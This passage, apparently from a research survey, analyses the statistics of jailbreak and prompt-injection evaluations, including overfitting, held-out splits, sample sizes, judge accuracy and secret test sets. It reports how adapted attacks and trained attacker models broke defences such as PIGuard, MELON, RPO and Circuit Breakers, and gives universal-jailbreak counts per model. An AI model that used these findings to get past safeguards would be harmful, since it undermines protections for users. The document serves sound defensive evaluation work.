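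A simple comparison of seen and unseen requests can't separate overfitting from a difference in difficulty, but tuning two attacks can. The researcher splits the requests at random into groups 1 and 2, tunes attack A on group 1 and attack B on group 2, and tests both attacks on both groups. Let A₁ be the success rate of attack A on group 1, and so on. The estimate is

overfitting = [ (A₁ − B₁) + (B₂ − A₂) ] / 2.

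Each bracket compares two attacks on the same group of requests, one tuned on that group and one not, so differences in difficulty between the groups cancel out. Suppose group 1 is 10 points easier and tuning on a request adds 8 points.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A (tuned on group 1) | 68% | 50% |
| Attack B (tuned on group 2) | 60% | 58% |

The formula gives the correct overfitting effect of 8 points, and would still do so if one attack were stronger than the other by the same amount on both groups. A researcher who looked only at attack A would see a gap of 18 points and might attribute all of it to overfitting. With attack B alone, the success rate would be 2 points lower on seen requests than on unseen ones, and the researcher might conclude that there was no overfitting.

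The estimate is also more precise, because it compares the two attacks on the same requests. With 50 requests in each group, success rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two attacks' results, its standard error is 5 percentage points, compared with 10 for a single attack's gap. Differences between training runs add to both errors, so the researcher should train several attackers on each group.

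To test whether an attack depends on the kind of request, a researcher can leave one hazard category out of the tuning, then try the attack on unseen requests from that category and from the others. A random split can't test this because the tuning and test groups contain the same mix of categories. Repeating the test with a different category left out each time keeps one hard category from determining the result. If the attack works on unseen requests from the tuned categories but fails on the omitted ones, it generalizes within the tuned categories, and its success rate applies only to them.

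## What if the defence was tuned on the test set?

Developers of defences use fixed test sets too. A team building a filter might collect 100 jailbreak prompts, adjust the filter to stop the ones that work, and repeat until almost none do. This biases the reported ASR downwards instead of upwards, so the model looks safer than it is.

Suppose the team writes 36 versions of the filter in advance, and each would let through 10% of all such prompts. On 100 prompts, the version with the lowest score will let through about 4% on average, if the scores are independent. Publishing that score would understate the true rate by about 6 points. The published rates for some defences have been wrong by more than 90 points, which this kind of selection can't explain.

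### Two ways to fit a static attack set

A static attack set is a fixed list of ready-made attack prompts. A defence can fit the prompts on the list, for example by learning their exact wording, and still let through new prompts of the same kind. Training on leaked test items can have this effect even if nobody looks at a test score.

A defence can also overfit to the type of attack in the test set. If every prompt uses role-play, a filter can learn to block role-play. It will then stop new role-play prompts too, but it may miss a request written in a cipher.

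We can separate the two problems by comparing three success rates: the reported rate on the static set, the rate on fresh prompts from the same source, and the rate for attacks adapted to the defence.

adapted ASR − reported ASR = (fresh static ASR − reported ASR) + (adapted ASR − fresh static ASR)

The first bracket measures how far the defence has fitted the particular prompts. Adaptive data analysis deals with this bracket, because it compares a score on a sample with the average over the distribution the sample came from. The second bracket includes the effect of fitting the kind of attack. A fresh static sample of any size can't reveal this effect, because attackers who find that role-play fails will switch to something else, which changes the distribution. Adaptive data analysis therefore explains only part of the failure.

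### When fresh prompts look fine

Testing a classifier on new prompts from the datasets it was trained on can overstate how well it works on other datasets, as Fomin (2026) showed in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He used 18 public datasets to train classifiers that tell malicious prompts from harmless ones by reading a language model's internal activations. On new prompts from the same datasets, a classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.997, which is the chance that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. When he left one dataset at a time out of the training and tested on that dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

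The table gives the accuracy on the six datasets with an official test split.

| Dataset | New prompts, dataset used in training | Dataset left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so the small gaps in the last two rows mean little. The larger gaps probably arise because each dataset has its own style. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Several datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to classify its prompts correctly.

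Leaving out a dataset is still a milder test than a real attacker would pose. As Fomin points out, it measures how well a classifier handles a different fixed set of prompts, none of which was designed to evade it.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guardrails, models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Sampling error can't explain a 57-point fall, since the standard error on 145 prompts is about 4 points. Young suspects that some guardrails had trained on the public prompts. But many of the new prompts also used different framings, such as business or research scenarios, so the fall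 mixes the two kinds of fitting.

### Twelve defences against adapted attacks

The best-known evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who tested 12 defences with adapted attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds protective text to the prompt. Its developers had optimised this text against a collection of earlier attacks. Circuit Breakers trains the model itself on examples of attacks. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and on all of them against Circuit Breakers.

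Most of the other defences were meant to stop prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model processes). MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore such instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents that use tools. An automated search raised it to 96%, using one language model to propose new versions of the hidden instruction and another to score the results, with up to 800 tries per case. The table gives some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model.

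| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adapted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| MELON | Reruns the model without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 0% | 71% |

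The columns differ in more than adaptation. The static attack uses one template, while a case counts as broken under the search if any of several tries succeeds. The first row has no defence to overfit, yet its ASR still rises by 70 points. Spotlighting's gap of 71 points isn't evidence that it was fitted to the static attack, because that attack worked almost as well with Spotlighting as without it.

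PIGuard and MELON stopped the static attack completely, but they protected against the search in only 29% and 11% of cases, respectively. A developer who relied on the static results would have greatly overestimated how much these two defences help.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants didn't know whether a defence was in place, but they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios covered by both the contest and the automated search, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the participants, since a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75%. An adapted ASR can therefore be too low as well if the evaluator relies on a single method of attack.

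The contest also shows that a broken defence can still make attacks harder. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. At 0.4%, an attacker would need about 750 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Nasr and colleagues warn that small static tests create "a high risk of overfitting", a warning that applies to both kinds of fitting. They add that real attacks will differ from the ones in the test, which is why collecting more prompts of the same kind wouldn't be enough.

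Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also notes that a model trained on handmade attacks may fail on unseen ones, even in the same scenario, because the handmade attacks cover too narrow a range.

### A smaller attack budget

An attacker with 800 tries and detailed feedback is a demanding test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker six rounds of revision, with only each version's success rate as feedback. The same hidden text also had to work across different users' requests. On GPT-4o-mini, the ASR still rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter.

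Without a defence, the static attack succeeded on 43% to 88% of tasks, depending on the task type, and the adapted attack succeeded on 52% overall, so adaptation gave no clear advantage against the unprotected model. A generally stronger attack is therefore unlikely to explain the gains against the filters, which makes them better evidence of fitting than the gaps in the previous table.

The 28% success rate may be somewhat inflated by selection bias, if the researchers measured it on the same tasks they used to choose the best version. That bias can't explain the whole figure, though, because versions that never worked would all have scored zero.

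Ma and colleagues also found that the filter, PIGuard, let through 17.3% of attacks when the user's request specified the whole action, and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside text, such as a to-do list. In the second case, the attacker can write the harmful step as an ordinary entry in the list, so a filter that looks for text resembling an injected command has little to detect.

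Progent, DRIFT and ROPE held up better because they restrict what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise attacks, so rewording an attack helps less. Their ASR stayed at or below 11% for every type of task, although DRIFT lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on normal tasks by 18 percentage points. A low static ASR can therefore be roughly right. But according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), developers of such systems still report most of their main results on static benchmarks, and nobody has yet independently tested the whole class of defences with a standard set of adapted attacks.

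### When the better defence depends on the attack

Static tests may understate ASR more for some defences than for others, which would make them unreliable for choosing the best one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with some of the lowest static ASRs had ASRs of up to 50% under adaptive attacks.

In the prompt injection experiment by Shah and colleagues, the ranking of the two defences, BCT and ACT, reverses between the static test and the trained attackers. The static test used four fixed types of injection on everyday instructions from AlpacaFarm. The table compares the results of both tests.

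| Target model | BCT, static | ACT, static | BCT, trained attacker | ACT, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% | 39.3% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 17.8% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.1% | 2.0% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0% | 0.2% | 80.6% | 63.0% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT looks about 12 points better on the static attacks but 20 points worse under the trained attacker. The 20-point difference is about three standard errors if the two results are independent, but each attacker was trained only once.

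The two tests also use different measures. The static figure is the average success rate over the four types of injection, while the trained attacker succeeds if any of eight attempts works. That difference alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose each attempt against one defence has an independent 10% chance of success on every task, while another defence always fails on 37% of tasks and never on the rest. The attack success rate against the first defence is 10% with one attempt and 57% with eight, while the rate against the second is 37% in both cases. A one-attempt rate for the trained attackers would show whether this reversed the ranking on GPT-OSS-20B.

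The trained attacker wasn't the strongest possible either. Against ACT on this model, it did slightly worse with eight attempts than the fixed injections did on average. A real attacker could use both, so 37.0% is probably too low.

The order reversed on only one of the five models. The other rows show a different problem, with static rates of 3% or less but rates of 59% to 98% under the trained attacker. Both defences had trained on simple injected commands and on injections that begin with a forged reply. The static test included both types, so it mainly measured how well the defences handled familiar kinds of attack. The two models with the highest static rates had the lowest rates under the trained attacker, though with five models this could be a coincidence.

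Low static rates were more reliable in the jailbreak experiment. With ACT, the static attack success rate was below 5% on GPT-OSS-20B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, and the trained attackers succeeded on at most 1% of requests.

### What zero successes can prove

A developer may test a defence on hundreds of prompts and find that none gets through. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result is worth. If each of n independent tests succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

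(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. This is the "rule of three" from medical statistics. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most about 3% after 100 tests without a success, 0.57% after 520 and 0.14% after 2,100.

These results are more informative about common failures than rare ones. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Finding no harmful responses in 520 tests shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 tests 59% of the time.

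The 3/n bound assumes that the developer finished the defence before the test. If the developer picks the best of k filters written in advance, the union bound raises the limit to about (3 + ln k)/n. For 36 filters and 100 prompts, this is 6.6% instead of 3%. A developer who keeps revising one filter until no test prompt gets through will reach a success rate of zero whether or not the filter blocks new prompts, so the result is not evidence that it does.

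Related prompts weaken the bound too. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Even a correct bound applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. PIGuard stopped the static attack in all 80 of the AgentDojo cases that Nasr and colleagues used, so the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3.7% on that attack's success rate. The adapted search succeeded in 71% of cases. These results are compatible because all 80 static cases used the same attack template on different tasks, which makes them a single observation about attacks in general. Kaur makes the general argument with an extreme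 case, in which a model fails only on prompts that almost never occur in the test but make up nearly all of its real use. A perfect test score then puts no limit on the model's real failure rate.

Zero successes also mean little if the attack would have failed without the defence. The static AgentDojo attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, and Ma and colleagues measured a 0.3% success rate on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Any defence added to these models will appear to work. Kaur therefore recommends running the same test on a model known to have the weakness, as a positive control.

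The same reasoning applies to adapted attacks, but evaluators have to count them differently. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, so a failure doesn't justify a bound of 3/100, though it can still be strong evidence. Suppose that such a campaign would break 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the defence is weak rather than strong by nine. If the campaign would also break 85% of strong defences, it divides them by only 1.5. Evaluators can estimate the success rate against weak defences with a positive control, but Kaur finds that AI laboratories almost never report it.

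## Which fresh-sample protocols restore validity?

An evaluator can get a trustworthy success rate by testing the finished attack on requests that had no influence on it. Existing statistical methods are enough for this, but the evaluator has to fix most decisions before the test and use more requests than many jailbreak papers do.

### The held-out protocol

The team with 36 versions of an attack could test how well its best version works on new requests as follows.

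1. State the claim, including the population of requests, the number of attempts per request and the definition of success. The US standards agency NIST, in its guidance AI 800-3, treats accuracy on a benchmark's own questions as just one of two measures of performance. A team that only wants to describe its results on the list can stop here.
2. Remove unusable requests before running anything. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that AdvBench asks for a music video, which a text model can't produce.
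3. Put similar requests into groups, by topic and source, and divide the groups at random into a tuning part and a held-out part.
4. Tune the attack on the tuning part in any way and for as long as the team likes.
5. Freeze the attack, the budget, the target model's settings, the judge and the stopping rule.
6. Run the frozen attack once on the held-out part, with new responses and a judge that played no role in the tuning. A per-request attack may still search on each held-out request.
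7. Report the success rates on both parts, the number of requests and groups in each, and the number of versions tried.

If the team looks at the held-out score, changes the template and runs the test again, the held-out requests have become tuning requests. The team may test several finalists, provided it reports all of them. With five finalists, 99% intervals keep the chance that at least one interval is wrong to at most 5%, but each is about 31% wider than a 95% interval.

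Reports often lack the basic counts behind a harm rate. Kaur looked at nine public disclosures from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Readers also need to know whether a rate counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 states that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses from the card.

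### Why the ordinary interval is valid again

Let A be the attack that the team ends up with, and α_A its true success rate. A depends on the tuning requests, perhaps in a very complicated way. But the held-out requests are independent of A. For any particular attack a that the tuning could have produced, the number of successes on n held-out requests therefore follows a binomial distribution with success probability α_a, and a 95% interval misses α_a at most 5% of the time. Averaging over all the attacks that the tuning could have produced gives

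P[ interval misses α_A ] = Σ P[ A = a ] · P[ interval misses α_a, given A = a ] ≤ 0.05,

where the sum runs over all possible attacks a.

This formula doesn't include the number of versions or the length of the attack's description. For a 20-token suffix scored on the 100 requests used to tune it, counting bits gave a useless bound of 102 points. On 100 held-out requests, the selection bias is zero and the margin of error is at most about 10 points.

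The argument assumes that the requests are drawn independently from the population the claim is about. If the team splits a public list at random, the held-out part is a random sample of that list, so the interval applies to requests like those on the list. The split can't show how closely the list resembles what real attackers ask for.

### How many requests?

To estimate a success rate α to within w on either side, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

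n = 1.96² · α(1 − α) / w²

independent requests.

| Margin of error | Success rate near 50% | Success rate near 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 35 |
| 5 points | 385 | 139 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

A measured success rate of 50% on 100 held-out requests is enough to show that an attack is a serious threat, but not to rank it against attacks with similar rates. If two attacks each succeed about half the time and their results are independent, an evaluator with 100 requests has an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap. If their results on the same requests have a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator has the same chance of detecting a 14-point gap.

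Developers of defences need far more prompts to show an improvement when harmful responses are already rare. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with a one-sided test.

Setting requests aside for tuning makes the test smaller and its margin of error wider. Splitting JailbreakBench in half leaves 50 test requests and a margin of 14 points. But the tuning set can often be small. Maple, Yucel and colleagues chose their attack configurations on about 15 requests, and Burzyński and colleagues trained useful attackers on eight. A team that tunes on 60 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests still has 253 for the test, which gives a margin of about 6 points. HarmBench's official split leaves 410, for a margin just under 5 points. AdvBench has 520 requests, but many of them are nearly the same, which limits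 how much its larger size can narrow the margin.

### Similar requests

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of requests within AdvBench and within HarmBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-identical to another one. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its requests duplicated at 0.85.

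If near-duplicates land on both sides of the split, the held-out part is no longer fresh. AdvBench, for example, has 24 bomb-making requests. If a team tunes on a random fifth of the dataset, any bomb-making request in the held-out part has a 99% chance of having at least one near-duplicate in the tuning part. Keeping each group of near-duplicates on one side of the split prevents this.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) combines StrongREJECT with AdvBench and removes the requests that appear in both, leaving 808. It then splits each set at random, so near-duplicates within AdvBench could still end up on both sides of the split.

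The other problem is that similar requests carry less information than their number suggests. The same developers applied 12 jailbreaks to each request, producing 9,696 prompts, half of them for testing. For a claim about new requests, the test's sample size is at most 404 requests, not 4,848 prompts. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) call multiplying prompts this way "bulking" and suggest that benchmark developers state how many original prompts and templates they started from.

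*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, gives the example of a set of 200 harmful queries, 66 of which come from one source and fall into just 28 groups. Counting each group once leaves 162 effective queries, so an interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

This correction may be too small. If every query has equal weight in the average, and queries in the same group always succeed or fail together, the effective number is

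n² / (sum of the squared group sizes).

The largest groups in *FUSE* have 12, 9 and 7 queries, and they have a lot of influence because the formula squares group sizes. The formula gives an effective number of 82, in which case the interval is too narrow by a factor of 1.56. An effective number of 162 would be about right if results within a group had a correlation of 0.16. An evaluator can avoid guessing the correlation by averaging the results within each group and calculating the standard error from the spread of those averages. Giving each group equal weight is simpler, but it changes the population that the success rate describes.

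When successes are very rare, Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact binomial formula, which is meant for whole numbers of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary exact interval alongside one from a model that accounts for the grouping, such as the beta-binomial, which lets the success rate vary between groups.

### A staged test of 1,500 jailbreaks

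An evaluator with many attacks can't practically run all of them on hundreds of requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI handled this in July 2026. FAR.AI built 1,500 attack variants by combining known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. It tested these against models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI in five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

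For each model and domain, a variant had to pass three stages:

- At least 4 successes on 8 requests.
- At least 12 successes on 24 other requests.
- At least 54 successes (75%) on the full set of 72 requests.

A variant that passed the last stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. Staging greatly reduced the number of tests. Running every variant on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 tests per model, while the first stage took 60,000.

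Each domain has 72 requests, 36 technical and 36 more openly harmful, so the final set of 72 must include the 8 and the 24 used earlier. If a variant passed the first stage partly by luck, that luck therefore also raises its final score.

The effect is tiny. Take a variant with a true success rate of 70%, and assume the worst case, in which a request that worked once always works again. The variant passes the first stage 94% of the time. When it does, it averages 5.77 successes out of 8 instead of the expected 5.6. The extra 0.17 of a success raises the final score by

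0.17 / 72 ≈ 0.24 percentage points.

Reusing the 24 requests from the second stage adds about another 0.1 points. Both thresholds are so low that a strong variant usually passes them without luck.

Chance at the last stage matters much more. If we ignore the small effect of the earlier stages, a variant's probability of reaching 54 successes out of 72 depends on its true success rate as follows.

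| True success rate | Chance of counting as universal |
|---|---|
| 60% | Under 1% |
| 65% | 5% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 80% | 88% |
| 85% | 99% |

A variant with a true rate of 70% should not count, but it passes about one time in five. It can also pass in more than one domain, and FAR.AI's headline totals include every variant that was universal in at least one of the five. If its true rate is 70% in all five domains and the results are independent, it enters the total about seven times in ten.

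False passes and false failures don't cancel out when many variants are just below the threshold and few are above it. Suppose that, in one domain, 100 variants have a true success rate of 70% and 20 have a true rate of 80%. On average, 21 of the weaker variants and 18 of the stronger ones will pass, giving a count of 39 when only 20 are truly above the threshold. The count can therefore be badly wrong even if each variant's final score is almost unbiased. It needs its own correction, or a second set of requests to confirm the variants that passed.

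Timm and colleagues calculate how large a confirmation set should be, though they use the figure only to estimate an attacker's costs. To distinguish a true rate of 75% from one of 85%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the former and an 80% chance of accepting the latter, an attacker needs 103 samples. Keeping the chance of wrong acceptance at 5% requires a pass mark of 85 successes out of 103. If 75% on the sample were enough, a variant with a true rate of exactly 75% would pass about half the time. The cost model uses the 75% mark and counts the 8 screening samples towards the 103, whereas a confirmation set should consist entirely of new requests.

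The main finding doesn't depend on these details. Of the 1,000 random variants, 63 counted as universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the red-teamer's 500, 385 counted as universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, and again none did on the other two models. Luck near the threshold could change the Grok and Gemini counts, but it can't explain why the other two models had none.

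### Checking the judge on 600 responses

FAR.AI's judge combines three scores from GPT-5.4-mini, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. To validate it, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, with good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's verdicts matched the final human labels on 89.0% of responses. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

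The final labels are slightly biased in the judge's favour. Measured against the first-round labels, the judge had wrongly accepted 2.9% and missed 28.5%. The reviewers then relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge and the first label disagreed, without seeing either verdict. This was a sensible way to find labelling mistakes, but they didn't recheck the other 516 responses, where the judge and the labeller could both have been wrong. Rechecking only the disagreements can lower the measured error rates but can't increase the number of errors counted.

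The judge's mistakes probably make the count of universal jailbreaks too low. In the labelled responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, people confirmed 188 of the 194 successes the judge had recorded and found another 58 among the 206 responses it had rejected. If the same proportions held for a variant at the threshold, a recorded rate of 75% would mean a true rate of about 80%. This works against the inflation from variants just below the threshold, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

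Error rates also differ between domains and models. The judge missed 33% of successes in biology and 11% in cyber. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and attack method. FAR.AI reports accuracy by model, but apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models in its labelled sample were earlier than those it tested in the final round.

### Writing new requests

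If a team has already tuned on every request it has, it needs new ones. Newly written requests can't have influenced the attack, and no model can have trained on them. But they may differ in difficulty from the old ones, as the rebuilt image test sets did. The team can estimate the difference by testing both lists with an attack tuned on neither. Suppose that attack scores 40% on the old requests and 35% on the new ones, while the tuned attack falls from 61% to 48%. If the change in difficulty lowers both attacks' scores by the same amount, about 5 points of the 13-point fall would come from difficulty and 8 from tuning.

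Writing good requests takes work. To produce their 180 technical requests, Timm and colleagues had a language model draft candidates, three other models rate them, and two outside experts review each one that remained. The experts still partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where harmful and legitimate questions can look alike.

New requests stay fresh only until someone tunes on them. If the team publishes them, other developers may start tuning on them within weeks, and the next evaluation will need a new set of requests.

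### Renewable benchmarks

Automation makes a test set easier to replace. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues ran eight existing attacks on four small models to produce a large pool of attack prompts. They selected 500 prompts for each benchmark, favouring those that worked on several of the four models, and tested them on other models. When new models or attacks appear, anyone can rerun the process to get a new benchmark.

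The success rates on the four development models have selection bias, but the test models had no influence on the choice of prompts. Selection still worked well on the test models, where the most successful single-turn prompts had an average success rate of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the pool.

But the new prompts are all built on the same 200 requests from HarmBench, so a developer who has trained a model to refuse those requests may do well on every new edition. Many of the prompts also share a request. The 500 most successful single-turn prompts covered 155 of the 200 requests (77.5%), an average of more than three prompts per request. The margin of error for a claim about new requests should therefore reflect 155 requests rather than 500 prompts.

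A new edition is no longer a fresh test once developers tune on it, and the whole method becomes less useful as models become more resistant to the eight attacks. The program can accept new attacks and requests, but someone has to supply them.

### Secret test sets

A third party can keep the test requests secret and run the tests itself. Developers then can't find out whether an attack works on those requests, as they could with a public set.

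The largest example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Ghosh and colleagues describe two sets of 12,000 prompts drawn at random from one pool. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other confidential for official grades. MLCommons now offers sets of this size in several languages.

Drawing both sets from one pool also makes overfitting measurable, as in the Kaggle competitions. If a model gives unsafe responses to 5% of prompts, its scores on the two sets should differ by less than about 0.6 percentage points in 95% of cases, so a larger gap would suggest overfitting. That figure assumes independent prompts, but MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of others, and a random draw can put related prompts in both sets. The secret set may then be less fresh than it looks, which makes a small gap weaker evidence that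 nobody overfitted.

When test prompts are secret, outsiders can't check whether the requests are really harmful or the labels correct. Secrecy also weakens as the prompts are used. When a tester sends a secret prompt to a model through the developer's own servers, the developer receives the prompt. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) warns that developers may store such prompts and train later models on them. Ghosh and colleagues list the same danger, and suggest keeping prompts away from developers altogether or confirming with their engineers that nobody will record them. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set, and it can permanently ban a system whose developer breaks the rules. Even without a leak, every official score reveals a little about the hidden prompts, so some test organisers restrict how often and how precisely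 they report scores.

Secret test sets for jailbreaks are still rare. AILuminate's prompts represent users with at most a basic understanding of how to bypass safety measures, and Ghosh and colleagues say an expert who adapted to the model would succeed substantially more often. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark took its text requests from a public set of 1,200 prompts. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme with hidden test data, but according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes red-team testing from its scope.

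### Preregistration

Even with fresh requests, an evaluator can still choose the judge, the budget or the threshold after seeing the results. Preregistration prevents this if the plan is specific enough. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a check for a public plan timestamped before the evaluation was finished. The plan should cover the intended claims, the methods, the level of access to the model, and the criteria for selecting or excluding tasks. For red-team tests, Kaur would add the harm rate the test should be able to detect and the rule for turning results into a decision.

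The held-out protocol makes preregistration practical, because a team can explore freely on the tuning part of the data and register its plan only when it freezes the attack. This avoids the difficulty Gelman and Loken had with preregistration, since they usually learned what to test only by looking at the data.

A registered plan can't undo earlier tuning. If the held-out requests come from a public list, a team could tune on all of them, register the finished attack and report an excellent result, and readers couldn't detect the tuning. In a stronger protocol, the team publishes a digital fingerprint of the frozen attack, which would reveal any later change, and someone else writes or draws the test requests afterwards. The plan covers a single run, so if the team changes the attack and retests it, it needs a new plan and new requests.

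## Can one test set be reused safely, or its results corrected?

New harmful requests take a lot of work to write and review, so few teams could produce a fresh set after every change to an attack. A team can instead limit what it learns from a held-out set while tuning, which keeps the set useful for longer, or test freely and correct the score afterwards.

Limiting the feedback a team gets from the test set protects against adaptive tuning, but the guarantees are loose with only 100 requests. Correcting the results can be useful with that many requests, but only if the team wrote its variants before seeing how any of them did on those requests.

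### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between a team and its held-out set. The team has full access to its tuning requests but can consult the held-out requests only through the algorithm. Whoever runs it chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. Thresholdout handles each attack as follows:

1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
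2. Otherwise, it calculates the attack's success rate on the tuning requests and on the held-out requests.
3. It adds random noise to T.
4. If the two rates differ by less than this noisy threshold, it returns the tuning rate, which the team already knows.
5. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate plus some noise, and reduces the budget by one.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which limits how far the team can overfit the held-out set. Noise on a released rate has an average size of σ, and the noise drawn for each comparison is four times as large. The number of attacks that overfit the tuning requests has to stay below about n², where n is the size of the held-out set. Attacks that do about equally well on both sets don't count toward this limit, so the team can check a number of attacks that grows exponentially with n.

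Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 training items, 10,000 held-out items and 10,000 attributes. The labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. With ordinary access to the held-out set, the resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. With Thresholdout, the analyst got a valid estimate of about 50%. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

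### Thresholdout with 100 requests

The theorem behind Thresholdout gives an explicit condition on the size of the held-out set. Suppose a team wants to check 100 attacks with a budget of 5, and wants every answer to be within 10 points of the true success rate with 95% probability. The theorem sets σ = 0.1 / (96 ln 8,000) ≈ 0.00012, and its condition becomes

n ≥ 2B / (σ · 0.1/8) ≈ 6.9 million requests.

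This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constants are very loose. By Hoeffding's inequality, the team could get the same accuracy by testing each attack on its own 415 new requests, or 41,500 in total. The theorem's condition would require fewer requests than this method only if the team tested more than about 16,000 attacks.

In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 4 points and a noise level of 1 point, which is less noise than the proof requires. The standard error on 100 requests is ten times as large as on 10,000, so the equivalent settings would be a threshold of 40 points and a noise level of 10. With those settings, Thresholdout would often confirm a tuning score of 79% for an attack with a true success rate of 50%.

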